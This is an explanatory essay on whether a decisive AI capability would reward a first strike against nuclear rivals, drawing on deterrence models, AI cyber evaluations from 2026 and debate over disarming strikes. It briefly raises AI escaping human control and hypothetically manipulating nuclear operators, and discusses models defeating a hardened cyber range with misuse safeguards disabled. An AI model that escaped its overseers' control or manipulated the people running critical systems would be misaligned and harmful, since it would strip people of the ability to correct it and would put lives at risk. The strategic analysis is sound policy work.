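# Can existing treaties govern a first strike with a decisive AI weapon?

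## The argument that a decisive AI capability rewards striking first

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable an opponent's ability to retaliate. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union removed much of the incentive to strike first by putting nuclear missiles in underground silos and on submarines, where enough of them would survive an attack to inflict unacceptable damage in return. Strategists call this a second-strike capability. As long as both sides have one, the damage from retaliation would outweigh anything gained by striking first.

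Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect this arrangement to break down. They think the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could disarm its rivals and stay ahead of them permanently. The idea has reached US policymakers. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how the story of a race with China has since taken hold in the United States, and includes war among the dangers of such a race.

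A war over a decisive AI capability could start in two ways. A state in the lead might use its AI, or a weapon that the AI made possible, before others can counter it. Or a state that is behind might attack the leader's project before the leader finishes it, for example by bombing its data centres or sabotaging them through their networks.

Either attack can be pre-emptive or preventive. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes its opponent is about to attack. It makes a preventive attack when no attack is imminent, to stop an opponent from becoming more dangerous later. People who write about AI often say "pre-emptive" for both. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, for example, Mateusz imagines a "pre-emptive" Chinese strike on an American project that is close to success. That strike would be preventive unless China expected an American attack at any moment. The distinction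 matters because different fears motivate the two kinds of attack, and an agreement that reduces one fear may not reduce the other.

### From a small lead to a permanent one

The argument's central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's reading guide *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarises it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A state with this advantage could secure its preferred outcome against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. A decisive AI capability is an AI system, or a weapon made possible by one, that would give its holder such an advantage.

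Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known military version of the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took it up in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), though they fear the outcome and want states to deter it by threatening sabotage. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the shared position from these and similar texts and call it the "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, automated AI research compounds a small lead into military superiority, which leaves rivals unable to retaliate and gives the leader a lasting advantage.

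The compounding comes from AI taking over the work of improving AI. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, in *Situational Awareness*, puts recent gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms at about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. It then describes a scenario in which something like 100 million automated researchers speed up this trend tenfold, producing five orders of magnitude of gains in a single year. A six-month lead, which gives an efficiency advantage of about 1.8 times at the old pace, would give one of about 300 times at the new pace. For those six months, the rival would face systems far beyond its own. Bostrom likewise argues that a project that takes off just after the leader may still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

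The arithmetic holds if one grants the tenfold speed-up, but that speed-up is an assumption, and Aschenbrenner concedes several things that could undermine it. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a million times more research effort would not bring a million times more chips. The last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate, and good ideas may get harder to find. Aschenbrenner also passes on an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, who asks why tens of thousands of academics in machine learning do not already contribute more to progress at the leading companies. Aschenbrenner replies that automated researchers would waste fewer experiments on bugs and bad guesses, and so could get at least ten times as much out of the same computing power. The size of that gain is a judgement that nobody can check from first principles. Rendall and colleagues think the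 early stages of the loop are arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents.

For the argument to hold, faster research must then produce better weapons. "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition, which Aschenbrenner estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great an advantage, if AI packs a century of military progress into less than a decade. This assumes that factories can produce new weapons, and armies can adopt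 them, as fast as laboratories develop them. Aschenbrenner relies on robots to ensure this. The comparison also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

So the argument also needs a claim that the attacker could prevent retaliation. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors could find even the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, that swarms of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces on the ground, and that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every missile the defender still managed to launch. The case for striking first depends on this step, which has the least support. It relies on machines that no one has built and assumes that the defender does not adapt while the attacker builds them. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence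 would struggle to overcome.

Finally, the advantage has to last. Amadori and colleagues argue that the winner would stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force, and so make its position permanent. Bostrom calls the resulting order a singleton, a single agency that makes decisions for the whole world. This step assumes that rivals cannot steal or copy the system in time, that the people who built it can control it, and that the winner would want to go through with it. The second assumption separates the dominance doctrine from the view that superintelligence will escape human control altogether. On the third, Bostrom thought a human group less likely than a superintelligent machine to use an advantage in this way, and the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s against the Soviet Union.

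Mateusz separates claims that advocates of racing tend to conflate. Even if a decisive capability is possible in principle, the United States might be unable to build one soon enough to justify the effort. A race could then leave both countries in a stand-off like the nuclear one, with more dangerous weapons and nobody in charge.

However, Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. How quick they are depends on what each side expects to gain by striking first.

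### The fear that the other side is about to attack

At the start of the missile age, the economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could reason their way into war. In one of his examples, a householder comes upon a burglar, and both are armed. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because the other might, or because the other might fear being shot, and this reasoning has no obvious end.

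Suppose a state values peace at 100, striking first at 70, and being struck first at 0. If the chance that the enemy strikes is P, waiting has an expected value of 100 × (1 − P), so striking first is better once P exceeds 30%. Below that threshold, the state can be fairly suspicious of its enemy and still do better by waiting. Now suppose a decisive AI capability raises the value of striking first to 95, because the enemy can barely reply. The threshold falls to 5%. Both sides still prefer peace to any war, including one they win, but peace now lasts only if each is at least 95% sure that the other will not strike.

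The full model gives the same answer. Schelling (1980), in *Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a later edition of the study, allows for both sides attacking at once, which leaves each with zero, and sets the victim's loss equal to the attacker's gain. If h is the value of striking first as a share of the value of peace, peace is stable as long as P stays below 1 − h on both sides.

Schelling had expected a small risk of attack to grow gradually as each side's fear increased the other's. With calculating players, he found instead that either both sides hold back or both attack. In the main example, a first strike is worth half as much as peace, and each side has some chance of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20% on each side, both hold back, and each faces only that 20% risk. If it is 80% on one side, the steadier side attacks in self-defence,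 and the other sees this coming and attacks too. For two AI powers with a threshold of 5%, this means that a crisis could stay peaceful at a risk of 4% and turn into war at 6%, with little warning in the behaviour of either government. Schelling could produce the gradual spiral only by assuming that players react nervously instead of calculating, so that one side's fright makes it more likely to shoot, which frightens the other side, and so on.

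A low threshold is also harder to stay under for long. In Schelling's model, when the two sides take turns, the threshold applies to the enemy's total chance of attacking over all remaining turns. If the enemy has a 1% chance of attacking at each turn, the total passes 5% at the sixth turn and 30% at the thirty-sixth.

The argument so far assumes that a state prefers peace to victory, but a state that expects to run the world afterwards may prefer victory. If it values peace at 100 and a successful first strike at 120, it will attack even if it does not fear being attacked, provided it is sure of success. Schelling's remedy is to make success doubtful. If a surprise attack works only half the time and failure is worth nothing, the strike is worth 60, and peace holds as long as the risk of attack from the other side stays under 40%. Schelling concluded that a state can gain by paying for its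 enemy's alert system, or by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack.

Going first can also mean deploying a system before a rival does, without attacking anyone. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, warns that the potential gains would push both Washington and Beijing to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI just to keep the other from launching first. Under the definitions above, this is a race to deploy, but a government watching its rival switch the system on might find it hard to distinguish from an attack.

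### The fear of being weaker later

A state that is behind in AI may see no sign of an attack this year and still expect to be at the leading state's mercy next year. Why would the two not make a deal? Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to a risky and destructive war. War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so if they can agree on who would probably win, they can divide the stakes accordingly and keep what the war would have destroyed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's work to superintelligence, gives the example of an invented state, Strongland, that has an 80% chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. Giving Strongland about 80% of the stakes would spare both states the war.

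Fearon gives two main reasons why states fight anyway. First, states have private information about their own strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Second, they face commitment problems, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that a single mechanism connects preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks that grow out of a first-strike advantage, and wars over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. In each case, a large and rapid shift in power can cause war because the two sides cannot commit to keeping an agreement, even though there is always one that both would prefer to fighting.

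Aschenbrenner's plan for peace runs into this difficulty. Once it is clear that the United States will win the race, it would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits if China accepted rules against proliferation. But by then nothing would force the United States to keep its promises. Chinese leaders who foresaw this would have a reason to act while they still could. Aschenbrenner partly expects this, and writes of a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy gains a permanent lead.

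A simple model in the spirit of Fearon and Powell shows how large the shift has to be. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. One of them is in decline. It would win a war with probability p if it fought now and with probability q if it waited until the next period. War costs it c per period, and d is the weight it puts on the next period compared with the present one. If it fights now, it expects p − c in every period from now on, which adds up to (p − c)/(1 − d). If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most the whole prize today, worth 1. From then on the rising state has to offer only as much as the declining state could win by fighting at its new, lower strength. The declining state therefore attacks if

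(p − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d(q − c)/(1 − d).

Take an even chance of winning today (p = 0.5), a cost of war of 0.2 and a weight on the future of 0.9.

| Chance of winning if it waits (q) | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 3.0 | 3.25 | Peace |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 1.9 | War |
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | War |

The turning point is at a q of about 0.42. The bottom row shows the case of a decisive AI capability. A state with no chance of winning would give in rather than fight, so if it keeps the peace, it gets today's prize and nothing afterwards.

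The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the same fall from 0.5 to 0.3 came in four equal steps, one per period, there would be no war, because at each step the rising state could keep the declining one from attacking by giving it between 60% and 75% of that period's prize. A sudden drop leaves the rising state too little time to give enough. The speed of automated AI research therefore bears directly on the risk of a preventive attack.

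The losses a state would suffer in a war, c, discourage it from striking first. Even with q at zero, the declining state holds back once c exceeds 0.4, and attacking the data centres of a nuclear-armed country could easily bring losses that large. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that an attack might not stop the programme. But they also point out that the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be most likely if the other side's AI were plainly improving itself at runaway speed.

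Rivals can become less safe by learning more about each other, contrary to a common hope. Powell uses the 1930s to show this. Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, then fought once it was confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Proof that a rival was months from a decisive capability might likewise lead a state to fight.

The two fears also reinforce each other. A leader that understands why its rival might attack the project has to raise its estimate of P, and a small increase is enough to reach a threshold of 5%. The leader may then strike pre-emptively because it expects a preventive attack.

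### What a treaty could limit

Arms control, meaning agreed limits on weapons, can affect these calculations when a state develops or possesses a capability, deploys it, or uses it.

A limit on development or possession prevents the capability from existing or keeps a state from having it. In the preventive model, this keeps q high, because a state whose rival cannot build the system need not fear a sudden fall. A limit on deployment allows the capability to exist but restricts where or how a state may field it. Rules that keep certain systems out of range, or out of a military command network, make a successful surprise less likely, which was Schelling's way of making peace stable. A limit on use lets a state build and field what it likes but forbids certain attacks with the system, or certain attacks on others, such as bombing a rival's data centres. Such rules are usually the easiest to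 write, but they leave the payoffs almost unchanged. If a first strike was worth 95 before the state signed, it is still worth 95 afterwards, less the damage to the state's reputation from breaking its word.

Limits on development are the most far-reaching and give a cheat the most to gain. Aschenbrenner contrasts them with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. A side that secretly built more could not have escaped retaliation, so it had little to gain by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a secret crash programme offers a great deal to gain, and Aschenbrenner concludes that no agreement to limit development would be stable. That depends on how well the parties can catch a cheat. Verification, or checking that others are keeping the agreement, would have to expose a secret programme before its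 lead grew too large. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles.

States can put any of these limits into a treaty or a political commitment. A treaty is binding under international law. It usually needs domestic approval and often says how a party may withdraw, and a serious breach gives the other parties legal grounds to suspend their own obligations. A political commitment is a public undertaking with no legal force, which governments can agree on quickly and drop just as quickly. A treaty's legal force does not remove the commitment problem, because no court could enforce a judgment against a state that had disarmed all the others. The treaty has to restrain states before that point, while the other parties can still respond to a breach.

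## Whether an AI lead could disarm a rival, and how long it would last

The argument for striking first assumes that AI would let a state destroy a nuclear rival's ability to retaliate, and that the state would stay ahead long enough to use that advantage. Nobody can settle either assumption yet, but specialists know a good deal about what an attacker would have to accomplish, and test results from 2026 give some idea of how far current AI systems have come.

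### What a disarming strike requires

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) lists six things that an attacker has to achieve at once. Many nuclear-armed states plan to launch on warning, which means firing back when their sensors detect incoming missiles, before any land. The attacker has to strike too quickly for this or disrupt the warning system. It has to find every missile submarine at sea, each of which can carry hundreds of warheads, and destroy them all within minutes. It also has to find the large trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles, which are easy to destroy but very hard to locate once they disperse. It has to destroy missile silos, which stay in one place but take almost a direct hit to destroy and can launch faster than anything else. It needs missile defences for whatever survives. Finally, its leaders have to be willing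 to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

An attacker could also try to cut the networks that carry launch orders to the forces. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discuss this in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

An attacker trying to destroy a rival's entire nuclear arsenal has little room for error. Suppose the defender has 300 warheads, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a reliability of about 99.965% per warhead, or one failure in roughly 2,850 attempts.

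| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.965% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

Real failures would be correlated. Warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, and one flaw in the attacker's tracking software could spare a whole class of launchers. This makes complete success more likely and failure much worse. In the extreme case, where either all 300 warheads survive or none do, the average number of survivors is still three, but the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying everything and a 1% chance of facing the entire arsenal.

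Missile defence would help the attacker a great deal. If interceptors stop nine out of ten warheads that survive the strike in the top row, the chance that none gets through rises from 5% to 74%. The defender can undo this gain by hiding a few weapons well. Even if the attacker is certain to destroy 290 of the warheads, it has only about a one in a thousand chance of destroying the other ten if they are hidden separately and it has an even chance against each.

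Specialists disagree on the political question of whether a strike that left three warheads intact would count as a failure. According to Winter-Levy, most academic theorists think an attacker gains nothing meaningful by destroying 90% of a rival's arsenal, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker's country. US governments have long held instead that losing two cities is vastly better than losing twenty, a view known as damage limitation. A government that thinks this way might be tempted by a strike that others would call hopeless. AI could therefore weaken deterrence well before it made a perfect strike possible.

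### The case that AI could deliver it

Pimpale argues that the six requirements have protected nuclear states because meeting them is too expensive for an attacker, though physically possible. The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to counter an extra enemy weapon, relative to that weapon's cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is uneconomical. It would become economical if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000.

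AI would lower prices by taking over engineering and office work, which account for much of the cost of aerospace products. Rivals with weaker AI would still pay the old prices. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes up 28% to 48% of spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. Components are expensive for similar reasons. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by an order of magnitude, without any progress in robotics.

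A state in this position could run several huge projects at once. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and they could also find missile trucks. In clear weather, satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow any submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors, already in orbit, would shoot down any missiles the rival still managed to launch. To hit the rival's missiles before it could launch them on warning, the attacker could fire from its own submarines on low, flat paths that cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. More accurate missiles could also destroy silos with much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

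The estimate of costs is the weakest part of this case. In the example, the price of an interceptor falls by a factor of 100, but the forecast is for a factor of ten, which would only make an interceptor as cheap as the missile. Even a tenfold fall is hard to derive from the launch companies' accounts. If AI did all of their research, development, administration and sales for free, they would still have 31% to 51% of their present costs, a fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and cheaper parts.

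Even if interceptors cost no more than missiles, that would not be enough for the attacker, because a missile can release decoys along with its real warheads. Winter-Levy notes that decoys are often much cheaper to build than interceptors. Winter-Levy also cites a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but it could not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's. The system would be affordable at a tenth of the price, but Russia could still overwhelm it.

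### The case against

James Fearon, a theorist of commitment problems, does not think AI will make a disarming strike possible. He gives his reasons in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND published with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania.

Fearon's main objection is that the attacker could not know its chances. A strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. To establish with 95% confidence that a method fails no more than once in 2,850 attempts, the rate in the calculation above, the attacker would need about 8,500 realistic trials without a failure. Even one such trial against a rival's submarines and command networks would look like the start of a war. Simulations are a poor substitute because they can include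 only what the attacker already knows about the defender's forces, and the defender keeps the important details secret.

Submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar and most other signals, so navies mainly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors. Winter-Levy doubts that this would let an attacker reliably locate every submarine, since the sea is vast and getting noisier, and a defender can jam sensors or play recorded submarine sounds through underwater loudspeakers. Horowitz (2026) adds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that underwater drones are too small to carry much power and cannot easily communicate through water. Monitoring even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must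 use would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI.

Finding a missile truck suits AI better, since it involves searching many images for a known shape. But the attacker also has to hit the truck. As Horowitz points out, it takes time to pass on the truck's position and launch a weapon, and by then the truck has moved. A truck that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour in any direction could reach any point in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres during the 30 minutes that a land-based missile needs to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A ten-minute flight reduces the area to about 310 square kilometres, but doubling the truck's speed quadruples it. Weapons that follow a moving target could avoid this problem, provided that the tracking and communications never failed.

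As in the truck example, the defender typically does not need advanced AI to respond. Lalwani mentions dummy launchers and netting over roads, and in a crisis the defender could shoot down the satellites that watch its territory. Fearon suggests that a state could bypass missile defences by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's country or hiding them on the seabed. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies could not reach them.

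Command networks are difficult to eliminate. The American one includes more than 150 systems, and some command bunkers around the world lie about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Even a complete break in communications might not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a letter in which the prime minister may order the commander to fire back if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed.

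Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further than some other sceptics and argues that it may be impossible for any computer, however intelligent, to combine all the sensor data needed for a perfect strike. Winter-Levy stops short of that claim. Even if such a strike is possible, enough doubt about its success would deter a leader who had to risk the country's cities on an untested plan.

Fearon also objects to arguments that credit superintelligence with any power the laws of physics allow, because no defence could then be good enough. If a sceptic proposes disconnecting the nuclear command system from outside networks, for example, the reply is that the AI will brainwash the officers who run it. Fearon grants that there may be no answer to mass mind control, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among our five biggest problems in a world where it existed. The objection is reasonable,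 but it does not show that more modest capabilities are harmless.

History gives some support to both sides. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, so the United States had an advantage for years against what is supposed to be the safest part of a nuclear force. But it never came close to being able to find every submarine at once. Horowitz thinks AI surveillance is unlikely to undermine retaliation on present evidence, but he says the risk would grow if AI, batteries and communications all improved faster than most experts expect. In several fields, AI improved faster in 2026 than most experts had expected.

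### What AI achieved in hacking and cryptography in 2026

AI could change cyber operations sooner than any other part of a disarming strike, because they do not require new satellites or missiles. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published the results of its hardest test so far. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed the network, and its designers had not planted any way to break in. The AI models had to find their own way to take control of its most protected part.

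Two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest cybersecurity simulation in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The newest model typically needed about 15 hours and $168. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it.

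AISI's test was easier than a real attack in several ways, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automatic protection software was running, but no security team, human or AI, was looking for intruders or trying to stop them. A setup mistake gave the models better initial access than AISI intended, though they still had no login details. The network was also small and had no real users. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team.

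Disabling a state's nuclear retaliation would be much harder. The attacker would have to reach systems that are at least partly cut off from outside networks, then defeat many of them at once, even though they use different software and radio frequencies. It would probably have to stay undetected for a long time beforehand inside some of the country's best-protected networks, which are monitored for intruders. If the defender noticed the intrusion, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. The models in the AISI test, in contrast, could fail without consequences and try again.

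A disarming strike would also have to be far more reliable than a criminal cyberattack. Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which is excellent for a criminal who can move on to another company but terrible for a state that has only one chance. Even a successful cyberattack would leave the warheads intact. Fearon expects the effects of an attack on command systems to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

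A cyberattack could still make a physical attack more likely to succeed. Winter-Levy thinks it might delay the defender's response, giving the attacker more time to find submarines and launchers. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably couldn't hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but could slow it down or make its operators doubt what they see. These effects matter most in the first ten to thirty minutes, when the defender has to decide whether to fire.

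Models went from never solving the network to always solving it in one generation, so a judgement about what AI can do to military networks could go out of date just as quickly. AISI also regards the results as a minimum, since better tools or human guidance could improve them. An attacker would still need to defeat many separate systems at once and deal with the weapons themselves. These obstacles do not depend on the hacker's skill and will last longer.

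Four days after the AISI result, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications secret and proves who sent them. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

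Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported similar findings in July. It described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Nuclear forces also depend on cryptography, because commanders must be able to confirm that an order is genuine. An attacker who could forge or read orders might sow confusion or learn where forces were. But the companies did not report any weakness in military systems, and a state can protect its most important messages in other ways. Fearon suggests adding printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. No mathematical discovery can break encryption that uses a truly random key, if both sides keep the key secret and use it only once. An attacker who could read a submarine's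 messages would also still have to sink it. The joint statement is better evidence of how quickly AI can overturn a technical assumption trusted for decades, and of how quickly defenders can start to replace it once warned.

### How long a lead would last

At the end of 2026, the best publicly available Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. The real gap may differ, because companies also have unreleased models, including those that produced the cryptography findings. At the recent pace of progress, a lead of some months gives only a modest advantage. The first-mover argument therefore depends on the lead growing or mattering far more than its size suggests.

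Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that there may be no threshold at which AI becomes decisive against anyone who has not yet crossed it, though proponents of a race often imagine one. If AI progresses in many small steps, a state at step 30 might dominate a rival at step 15 but not one at step 29, so it could win the race and gain very little.

A trailing rival can also catch up without matching the leader's research. It can train its own model on answers from the leader's model, a technique called distillation. It can also steal the weights, the numbers a model learns in training that contain its abilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level protects against a powerful state's most determined efforts. In 2025 observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three. A thief would still need enough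 chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it, so a theft would not make the two states equal. But it could erase much of the lead overnight, and the leader might not know.

A discovery can also lose its value without being stolen, if a rival makes it independently. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in internet cryptography at about the same time. Both are American companies with similar resources, so this does not prove that a Chinese laboratory could have done the same. But the companies said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

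Automated research might still turn a short lead into a large one, as Aschenbrenner expects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept this possibility for the sake of argument, but reply that such rapid progress would make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state would have a decisive advantage. This weakens the case for racing, because the winner might not be able to use what it had built. It does much less to reassure the state that is behind, because a superintelligence that nobody controls may be at least as dangerous to that state as one that obeys its rival.

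A lead in AI also has to become a lead in something that can win a war. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or is about to, but concludes that it would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would have to apply the technology to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and this might not always work. Fearon argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, and then thousands of decisions about how an army should organise, supply and train for it. These decisions set parts of a government against each other, and a more intelligent computer cannot simply calculate the answer. Economic strength does not overcome a nuclear deterrent either. North Korea's economy is tiny beside those of the United States and South Korea, but the two have had little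 success in forcing it to give up its weapons.

Winter-Levy argues that danger arises when a state can turn progress in AI into a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. This can happen because AI advances very quickly, or because a rival government takes too long to respond to something it could easily have handled.

Pimpale's projects do badly by this measure. The United States plans to launch the first of its new radar satellites in 2028, and the forecast for the whole programme runs to the mid-2030s. Rivals could watch the satellites and interceptors go up. If the leader is only six months ahead in AI, those rivals would also have nearly as much AI help designing countermeasures as the leader had designing the system. The programme could produce a disarming capability only if the AI lead widened greatly during construction, or if AI cut construction from years to months.

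A short lead would be easier to exploit with software than with new hardware. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. A better AI model could search them within weeks and perhaps locate many of a rival's launchers, which existing missiles could then attack. Rivals would see nothing being built and might not know that they had become more vulnerable. This is the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to create a temporary opportunity to disarm a rival. However, it would help much more against truck-mounted launchers than against submarines, and the attacker could not check whether the AI had found every launcher. Military organisations are also slow to rely on new systems, particularly when a mistake could destroy their country.

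The two premises are therefore in tension. The changes that would do most to disarm a rival take a long time to make and are easy to see, while those a state could make within a short lead are less visible but leave more weapons untouched. Only a very fast acceleration of AI, combined with equally fast manufacturing, would remove this tension, and nobody has yet shown that either is possible on the necessary scale.

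### Why a mistaken belief could still lead to an attack

Rendall and colleagues worry that even an unfounded fear of being disarmed could lead a state to attack. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage share this worry in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

The leading state could also overestimate its own AI. Horowitz describes how people typically overestimate a new technology, then lose faith in it, and only later learn what it can do. The first stage is the most dangerous for nuclear stability, because leaders may think that AI surveillance gives them an advantage and take more risks in a crisis. On a smaller scale, American crews in 2003 trusted their Patriot air-defence systems too much and shot down friendly aircraft that the systems had misidentified. If an AI's estimate of the chance of destroying each warhead was 99.965% when the true figure was 99%, a 5% chance of complete success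 would look like 90%, and no test could reveal the error in advance.

Fearon thinks a cold-blooded attempt to disarm a rival is unlikely, since few leaders would think they had enough to gain. The greater risk is the reciprocal fear that Schelling studied, in which each side in an intense crisis fears that the other will strike first. A state may be confident that its submarines are safe and still worry that the enemy thinks it can find them.

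The state that is behind has reason to act earlier. Pimpale expects that governments which lose confidence in their deterrents will build more weapons, rely more on launch on warning and look for ways to attack their rivals' satellites, chip factories and AI projects. Some measures that protect a nuclear force also make accidents more likely. A government that fears an enemy might cut its communications may let lower-ranking officers launch without an order from the capital. This makes a disarming strike harder, but it gives more people the power to start a war over a false alarm.

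Such a belief would be difficult to correct. The leading state might sincerely think that its AI could not disarm anyone, but it could not prove this without revealing what the AI can do and how its own forces work. CNAS also expects that AGI may not arrive in a single event and that outsiders may not be able to observe its arrival. A rival would then have to decide whether to attack without knowing if the capability it feared already existed, was still months away, or would never come.

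## The United Nations Charter and attacks made to use or stop an AI lead

The United Nations Charter restricts when a government may use force, whether that government fears a rival's AI or holds the lead itself. The 1945 treaty binds all 193 member states, but it does not limit what they develop or possess.

The law of armed conflict is a separate set of rules on how states fight once a war has begun, including which buildings they may attack. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally. A state can therefore start an illegal war by bombing a lawful military target, and a state that is lawfully defending itself can still break these rules by its choice of target.

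### The ban on force and the exception for self-defence

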